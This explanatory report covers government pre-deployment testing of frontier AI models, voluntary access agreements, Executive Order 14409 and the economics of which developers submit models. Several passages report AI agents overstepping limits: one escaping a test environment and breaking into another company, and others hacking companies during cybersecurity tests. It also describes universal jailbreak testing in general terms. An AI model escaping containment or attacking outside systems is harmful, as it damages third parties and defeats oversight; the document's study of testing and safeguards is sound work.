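# Common government pre-deployment testing as a shared input to frontier AI release decisions

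## Release decisions by rival developers and the case for a common test

In government pre-deployment testing, a state body examines an AI model before its developer offers it to customers or the public. The testing mainly covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models. Since 2024, institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom have tested some of them before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and each makes the final decision about releasing its own model. The results can serve as a common assessment, a single set of findings that several developers, or everyone deciding about a model, can use as evidence. Such an assessment might make it less likely that the most optimistic of several rivals releases a dangerous model, but this is disputed.

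The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by autumn 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The British institute, UK AISI, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It later linked the new name to a more focused remit. It has no legal power to demand models and relies on the goodwill of developers, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

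### What a developer decides, and how far it can change its mind

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when and to whom to make a model available, and with which safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers often choose something between full release and no release. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, but limited access to a group of partners working on cyber defence (Airbus Protect, 2026).

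A company cannot take back a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can copy and run them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 explains that users can then cheaply remove the trained-in refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch weaknesses discovered later. A model that runs only on the company's own servers is easier to withdraw, but withdrawal does not recover laboratory instructions that a user has already saved or remove an attacker who is already inside a network.

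Rivals also catch up with the leading developers. In mid-2026 AISI (2026) found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Trends Report uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users gaining easy access to it. Strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen this buffer, but a poorly safeguarded release can end it immediately.

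### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, and its result is called a capability finding. UK AISI built one such test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Opus was the reference model, meaning an earlier or rival model given the same test for comparison.

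The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. A newer version of the model has since cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capability. For the Trends Report, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In the Mythos test, performance was still rising when the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per attempt. It is therefore safer to read a capability finding as the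 minimum a model can do.

In a safeguard test, testers try to get a model to give answers it should refuse. A technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and one that works across many kinds of harmful request is a universal jailbreak. UK AISI timed its experts as they searched for universal jailbreaks that would extract help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later model took more than seven hours and required a new technique. This is progress, but by December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so a developer cannot infer one from the other.

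### The unilateralist's curse

When several well-meaning actors can each take some step alone, the step will happen more often than it should, because the actor who most overrates it goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did. He thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, so he had a dozen or two shipped from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

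In the formal model, several actors consider the same initiative, and any one of them can carry it out whatever the others want. All of them care only about the common good. The initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, but nobody knows what that value is. Each actor has an estimate equal to the true value plus an independent random error, and acts if that estimate is above zero.

The actors in this model are neither selfish nor biased towards action. The average of their estimates tends to be close to the truth, and closer as the group grows. But whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which tends to lie above the truth, by a wider margin the more actors there are. With as few as four actors, the chance that someone launches a moderately harmful project can reach about one half. Auctions have the same structure. The winning bidder is likely to have paid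 too much because, as Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, the price has to be judged against what all the other participants thought the item was worth.

Irreversibility makes the problem worse but is not a condition for it. Even a reversible step takes resources to undo, and the damage may come before anyone notices.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to do this. The actors can pool their data and reasoning before anyone decides. Or each can discount its own view by asking what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the most favourable of all, much as experienced bidders bid below their own valuation. Discounting works without any communication, but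 it requires a good guess about how many others are in the same position and what they know, and they doubt that people can usually manage the calculation.

The remaining remedy, moral deference, changes who or what makes the decision without changing anyone's beliefs. The actors might defer to a law, a vote or a single member of the group. In the paper's deliberately silly example, the tallest person decides. This removes the group's tilt towards action, but nothing corrects that person's mistakes. A majority vote does better because it in effect follows the middle estimate and ignores the outliers. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. National laws are less dependable for a problem that crosses borders, since the country with the most favourable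 view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it. Giving every party a veto tilts the group towards inaction, because the most pessimistic party decides for everyone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that unilateral action has mostly done good, and it cites Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among colleagues with the same clearance. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that deference to authority used to restrain people so strongly that the curse may have helped by offsetting it. If so, the principle applies where little else restrains action. Commercial AI looks like such a case, because competition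 adds to the pressure to release.

### Why shared information is only a partial remedy

A government test pools data, but each developer still makes its own release decision. In the paper's simulations, full sharing comes close to the best possible result, but there the actors pool everything they know and then act on the group's joint estimate. A test provides only some of that information and does not commit developers to act on a joint estimate.

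UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders have to accept some of the evidence on trust.

A harder problem is that people with the same facts often still disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that fully rational people must reach the same probabilities if they start from identical assumptions and their conclusions are common knowledge among them. Developers do not start from identical assumptions. They may differ on how many users would attempt an attack, how well hospitals or banks would defend themselves, and how much good the model would do in the meantime, and a hacking score does not resolve these differences. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (November 2024), which describes tests that the American and British institutes ran before the model's release that October, warned that its safeguard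 results could not on their own determine the model's risks. It added that companies and countries differ over which requests count as harmful. There is also no agreed way to show that precautions will work. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported UK AISI's view in late 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

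Still, shared testing helps reduce any disagreement that comes from not knowing what the model can do. If a company believes its model cannot complete a network attack and a test shows that it can, the test should correct that error.

### Where frontier developers depart from the model

The basic resemblance is that several companies can build frontier models, none needs a rival's consent to release one, and nobody knows the full consequences beforehand. The fit is looser in other respects. Each company decides about its own model, so "the same initiative" can only mean something like putting a given level of capability into public hands. Tests that rivals also take make it possible to compare their models' capabilities.

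Developers also think it matters who acts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal study of a race towards human-level general AI, considers an actor who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The worse such an actor expects a catastrophe to be, the stronger its reason to get there first, so worry about the danger speeds up the race. A common test of safeguards might weaken the actor's belief that its own work is safer, if it showed that the two companies were equally well protected. It might also confirm that belief, since UK AISI has found wide differences between companies.

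Commercial motives are the most obvious source of bias in release decisions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points to the profit incentive, fierce competition and the human tendency to believe that one's own work is good. Errors from these sources lean towards release instead of scattering evenly around the truth. Better evidence can correct an overestimate, but it does not change the reward for being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses an economic model to show how a first-mover advantage can induce firms to deploy too early. The strength of this pressure may vary. A working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, summarised by UChicago Harris (2026), suggests that incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety first.

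The assumption of independent errors also fails, because firms that build similar systems and test them in similar ways are likely to make similar mistakes. This weakens the curse in its strict form, since one developer is less likely to be far more optimistic than the rest. But it also means that developers can all be wrong together, and Choi and colleagues find that premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies grow more alike.

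Finally, developers release models one after another. The second company can watch what follows the first release, and Choi and colleagues show that firms may even wait too long to learn from the risks a rival takes. The second company can also tell itself that holding back would now prevent very little. The intervals between releases are short. A few weeks after UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

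### The claim and the two worries

The case for a common test as a restraint on the most optimistic developer rests on three premises:

1. A common assessment narrows disagreement about how risky a model is.
2. When disagreement narrows, the most optimistic judgement becomes less extreme.
3. Developers act on the assessment.

If judgements cluster around the truth, narrowing the disagreement between them almost automatically makes the most extreme one milder. Whether an assessment narrows disagreement depends on who sees the findings and how much of the dispute concerns things a test can measure. The commercial pressures just described give reason to doubt that developers will act on the assessment. The argument fails if any of these three steps fails, though a test may still be useful for other purposes, such as finding a flaw that the developer can repair.

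If a common test understates a danger, everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake at the same time, and their close agreement will look like confirmation. UK AISI's estimates show how far a careful tester can fall behind. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said in May 2026 that it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. Anyone who had planned around the eight-month estimate would have expected more time than they had.

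The other worry is that developers may come to rely on a single tester, which can be wrong, short of money or under political pressure, and have nothing comparable to replace it. By November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. That autumn the White House also asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that British access resumed after 17 days.

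## How governments gain access to models before release

A government institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it. Usually, the two sides sign a general agreement, the developer provides a version of a new model for a limited time, the testers report their findings, and the developer then makes its release decision. Governments have announced most of these agreements without publishing their full terms.

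### The agreements

In August 2024 US AISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These were the first agreements of this kind between the American government and the industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with each company on evaluation research.

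The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company that stopped submitting models would face no legal penalty. They also left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

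CAISI, as the institute was by then called, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and others on models already on the market.

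The two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST had renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had still not joined the arrangement in late June, when the White House was pressing it to sign.

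UK AISI's access grew out of a voluntary political commitment at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The British government later signed voluntary memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025). These agreements have given the institute a fairly steady supply of models to test.

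### The version, the setting and the time

A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests will do badly on a hacking test, even if it has the skill. For this reason, according to NIST, developers often provide CAISI with versions that have reduced or removed safeguards. The results show roughly what the model could do for someone who had jailbroken it or stolen its weights. To measure how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to get the same help, testers need the version the company intends to sell, with its safeguards in place.

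The stage at which testers receive a model also affects how useful their findings are. If they receive an early version, the developer has time to fix what they find, but further training may change the model and make the findings out of date. Results from a nearly finished version apply to the actual product, but the company may already have set a launch date. At a White House meeting in August 2026, companies were told they should share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

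Some of the testing takes place in classified settings, which the 2026 agreements allow. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and CAISI coordinates them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security.

Neither of NIST's announcements gives a minimum testing period. This gap matters because thorough elicitation can take weeks, as it did for UK AISI's Trends Report. Testers who had only a few days might report a lower score for the same model, which could falsely reassure the developer.

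### What the developer receives and decides

The testers share their findings with the developer, which can then fix weaknesses, strengthen safeguards, restrict access to the model, or release it as planned. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. The announced terms do not require a company to delay a release because of a bad result, or to explain a decision to release anyway.

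### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. His administration had mostly resisted AI safety measures until then, and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the change largely to Anthropic's announcement in April that it was limiting access to Mythos Preview. Most of the order is about defending government computer systems, but Section 3 covers the release of frontier models. That section, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main parts.

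The first is a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Agencies had 60 days to develop it and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), none of them from the Commerce Department. A month earlier, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing.

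The law firm Ropes & Gray says the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body is significant. It warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign companies might also hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence service.

Agencies may, but do not have to, share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This wording would let them show one company's results to its rivals, which a common assessment would require.

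The second part is a voluntary framework, which agencies were to design together with developers. It has three functions:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

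Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before a model's release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the public gets access after the partners. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the wording. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's.

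A designation has no automatic consequences for release, so the developer does not have to add safeguards or wait for approval. The order also directs officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered frontier models for defensive use where appropriate. The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

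The third part bars reading Section 3 to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause applies only to that section, and the order's general provisions preserve agencies' powers under other laws.

Ropes & Gray thinks voluntary terms may become an expected standard once most large companies take part, and that those that stay out may face informal pressure. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers.

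### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the administration had finalised its voluntary AI safety tests, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how agencies would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia went to the White House to review the framework. The administration had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and some have since had to rely on memory.

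Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, agencies would keep the model in a high-security environment, give access to only a limited number of government employees, and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

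The framework excludes open-weight models, although their release cannot be undone. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that these models did not yet match the top American systems.

The order envisaged a measured threshold, but the framework is looser than that if these accounts are right. In September, one person familiar with the process described the working definition as little more than the government telling companies that they know when they are building a new frontier model, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The article also reported that companies were still unsure how to approach the government and who would review their models. A White House official said implementation work was continuing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing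 AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

It is unclear whether agencies have used the framework. The White House asked developers that autumn to hold new models back from UK AISI until American reviews were over, so those reviews were still taking place. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so the reviews might have looked much the same without it.

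A review shortly before release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during development. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios, the framework contained no process for reporting such incidents publicly. In October, CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers shutting down unwanted activity, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

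### How the US government has held models back

In June 2026, before the framework existed, the American government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which in effect took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again, Forlini reports. The government's authority to restrict the models came from export control rules, not from the testing agreements.

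At the administration's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners that the government had approved, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information). OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release.

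OpenAI formally made its own release decision, but a company is likely to take such a request seriously when the same administration has just removed a rival's products from sale. In both cases the government substituted its judgement for the developer's. This is closer to the moral deference that Bostrom and colleagues describe than to a common assessment.

### European and state law

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Under the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a developer that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test its most powerful models, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators do not have to be government bodies. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if it searched early for suitable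 evaluators and found none.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but doing so helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to regulators. It does not require approval before release, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse.

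California relies on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to outside assessment and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Some members of Congress have proposed mandatory evaluation before release, including in the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which the Congressional Research Service still listed as proposed legislation as of July 2026.

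### Who tests and who can stop a release

| Arrangement | Who tests | Legal basis | Domains | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute's agreements, 2024 and 2026 | The institute, with evaluators from other agencies | Voluntary agreements | Capabilities and risks that bear on national security | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Several agencies; the NSA director designates covered models | Executive order; participation is voluntary | Cyber capability | The developer |
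| UK AISI | The institute | Voluntary commitments and memoranda | Mainly cyber and biological misuse, and safeguards | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer and independent evaluators; the Commission may also test | Binding law, with a voluntary code for showing compliance | Systemic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | The developer before release; the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal |
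| California's frontier AI law | The developer; outside evaluators are optional | Binding disclosure law | Catastrophic risks | The developer |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No test required | Federal export control rules | Advanced cyber capability in the Anthropic case | The federal government |

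## Which models are submitted and which are not

Voluntary testing may attract the developers who need it least. A careful company that expects a good result has little to lose by submitting its model, while a company with weak safeguards has a reason to stay away. Economists call this adverse selection. In insurance, the people keenest to buy cover are often those most likely to claim. In AI testing, low-risk developers would come forward instead, and the results would make the industry look safer than it is. The most optimistic developer may also see the least point in an outside test, in which case a common assessment would miss the release decision where it is most needed.

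An old argument in economics suggests that this problem should solve itself.

### Why silence ought to count as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, argue that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers will treat silence as bad news, because a seller with good news would have shared it. Nearly every seller therefore discloses without any law requiring it.

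Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, have models with risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, where a higher score means more danger. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders such as customers and insurers know the four scores but not which developer has which, so they assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. Every developer wants to look as safe as it can.

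| Developers still silent | Risk that outsiders assume | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 25 | A and B |
| C and D | 35 | C |
| D | 40 | Nobody |

By the end, D gains nothing from staying silent, because outsiders have already worked out its score. If frontier developers behaved like this, a government would only need to offer a test that people trusted, and would not need the power to demand models.

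### What lets a developer stay silent

The result depends on disclosure being free. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that even a modest cost stops the process partway. Suppose the cost to each developer of proving its score is equivalent to six extra points of perceived risk. A and B still disclose. C could lower its perceived risk from 35 to 30, but that five-point gain is less than the six-point cost, so it stays silent, as does D. Outsiders now assume 35 for both, which is too high for C and too low for D.

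Government testing takes staff time, can delay a release and risks leaking trade secrets. Developers may also be more reluctant to submit more dangerous models if they fear that a bad result will bring restrictions. Anthropic had long cooperated with the US institute but still came under export controls in June 2026. No public evidence shows that test results led to those controls, but other companies could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little protection.

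In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered outsiders who do not know whether a result exists. For example, an outsider might be judging a developer that is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, with a 50% chance that its model was never tested. A and B would disclose any result they had, so they would be silent half the time, while C and D would always be silent. The average risk of a silent developer is then (½ × 10 + ½ × 20 + 30 + 40) ÷ 3, or about 28. C, whose risk is 30, benefits from silence, and D looks much safer than it is because outsiders cannot distinguish it from a developer whose model was never tested.

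Some of the US institute's evaluations have covered unreleased models, so outsiders cannot match every evaluation to a model. If a company publishes no government result, it may have refused testing, been unable to get it, or received findings it prefers to keep private.

The theory also assumes that the audience treats silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. In theory, players should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and guessers should treat silence as a 1. In practice, players revealed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones, and many guessers were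 not suspicious enough of silence. The players who withheld had accurate beliefs, on average, about how guessers would react, so confusion does not explain their silence.

Guessers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies get very little feedback, since they seldom find out how dangerous an untested model was. If a model causes no visible harm in its first year, that may be due to luck.

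### Who has given access

In April 2024, five months after developers made their commitment at Bletchley, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given UK AISI a model to test before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Access improved soon afterwards. In June 2024 UK AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release.

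OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute that August, and the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company before the end of the year. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed 21 months after those first agreements, though they may have shared some models informally in the meantime.

In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). The article cited a New York Times report that officials had pressed the company in confidential emails. Meta said it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

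Sixteen days later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and let outside developers build on the Muse Spark family for the first time. Meta writes in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that without safeguards, it could not rule out "high risk" capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta's account of how it reached the decision mentions an earlier release to a small group of outside users, but no government test.

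Meta's position since then is unclear. Its staff attended the August meeting on the White House framework, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Meta among the companies taking part in the process. But attending a meeting does not commit a company to submit models, and neither Meta nor the US institute appears to have announced an agreement by early December. In October Meta claimed that a new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. If it does, the White House framework's exemption for open-weight models would apparently cover Muse Wonder.

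Meta's own figures show that its Muse Spark 1.1 was less capable at hacking than models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements. This makes Meta a less clear case of adverse selection than it appears. On CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59%, against 82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a harder set of hacking scenarios, it scored below 1% and GPT-5.5 scored 26%. It matched GPT-5.5 on a test of practical virology.

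It is harder to say whether Meta's safeguards are as good as its rivals'. Meta reports that harmful hacking requests succeeded 3% of the time against its model in one test and about 40% of the time against the same two rivals. But Meta ran this comparison itself, on safeguards it had designed. UK AISI had managed to jailbreak every model it tested, at least up to December 2025, which is a good reason to want an outsider to check. Meta does use private evaluators. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covers Apollo Research's testing of the first Muse Spark. Meta has also published an unwelcome finding about its own model, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were determined to hide bad news.

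### Early, restricted and outdated versions

A developer can take part and still submit a version that scores lower than the model people later use. The forum post on Claude 3.5 Sonnet infers that UK AISI had only shallow access in June 2024, because Anthropic described its techniques for getting around refusals as internal, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. This inference may be wrong, since it rests on what Anthropic didn't say, but testers who keep running into refusals can miss abilities that users will later find because they have far more time. The version of OpenAI's o1 that the institutes tested later that year was limited by a different problem: it had trouble using software tools.

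Meta's evaluation covered three versions of the same model: the model without external filters, the complete product with its filters, and a "helpful-only" variant not trained to refuse requests. A government test result means little unless readers know which version the testers had.

Updates raise the same problem after a test is over. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 less than three months after its report on version 1.0. The score on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises, rose from 65% to 93%, and the new version let outside developers connect the model to their own tools. Findings about version 1.0 would have been a poor guide to version 1.1. The agreements with the US institute cover "major new models", and a company might well consider a point release minor.

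### Models used only inside the company

The testing arrangements focus on models planned for release. If a developer never plans to share a model with trusted partners, the 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 never begin. A company can ask for a ruling on a model still in development, but it has to raise the matter itself.

A model that stays internal may never undergo government testing. Keeping it internal prevents customers from misusing it, but employees still can, thieves can steal the weights, and the model can cause damage while it works. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents.

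Disclosure theory is of limited use here. Outsiders can be suspicious of a company that releases a model without a government result, but they cannot conclude anything from silence about a model they have never heard of. A developer could submit every model it sells and hide its most capable one from the government without breaking any announced agreement.

### Kimi K3 and open-weight models from abroad

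None of the announced agreements includes a Chinese developer, so the institutes test Chinese models after release. CAISI did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, in two stages. Customers could use a hosted version from 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. This was too late to inform the decision to release the hosted version, but four days before the deadline for publishing the weights, a step Moonshot could not reverse.

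The testers ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 steps and was second best when UK AISI reported on Mythos Preview in April, three months earlier.

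They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The test measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on.

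UK AISI and CAISI called their Kimi K3 results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned a fuller test, on the same basis as its tests of other open-weight models, once the weights were public, so the better evidence could come only after Moonshot had decided to release them. The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, so some of the figures may date from after the planned release of the weights.

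TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published the weights under a custom licence. There is no public sign that the assessment affected Moonshot's decision. Hospitals, banks and software companies can still learn from tests like this what capabilities attackers will soon have, but the tests do little to restrain a developer that has no relationship with the testers.

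### Unwilling developers or too few testers

A model may also go untested because the institute lacks the staff to test it. The US institute has a small budget and has had trouble keeping a leader. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) complained in an August letter to the commerce secretary that one head had lasted four days in April and that the next had resigned in July after three months. More money and staff would help if the problem is capacity, but not if developers are avoiding the test.

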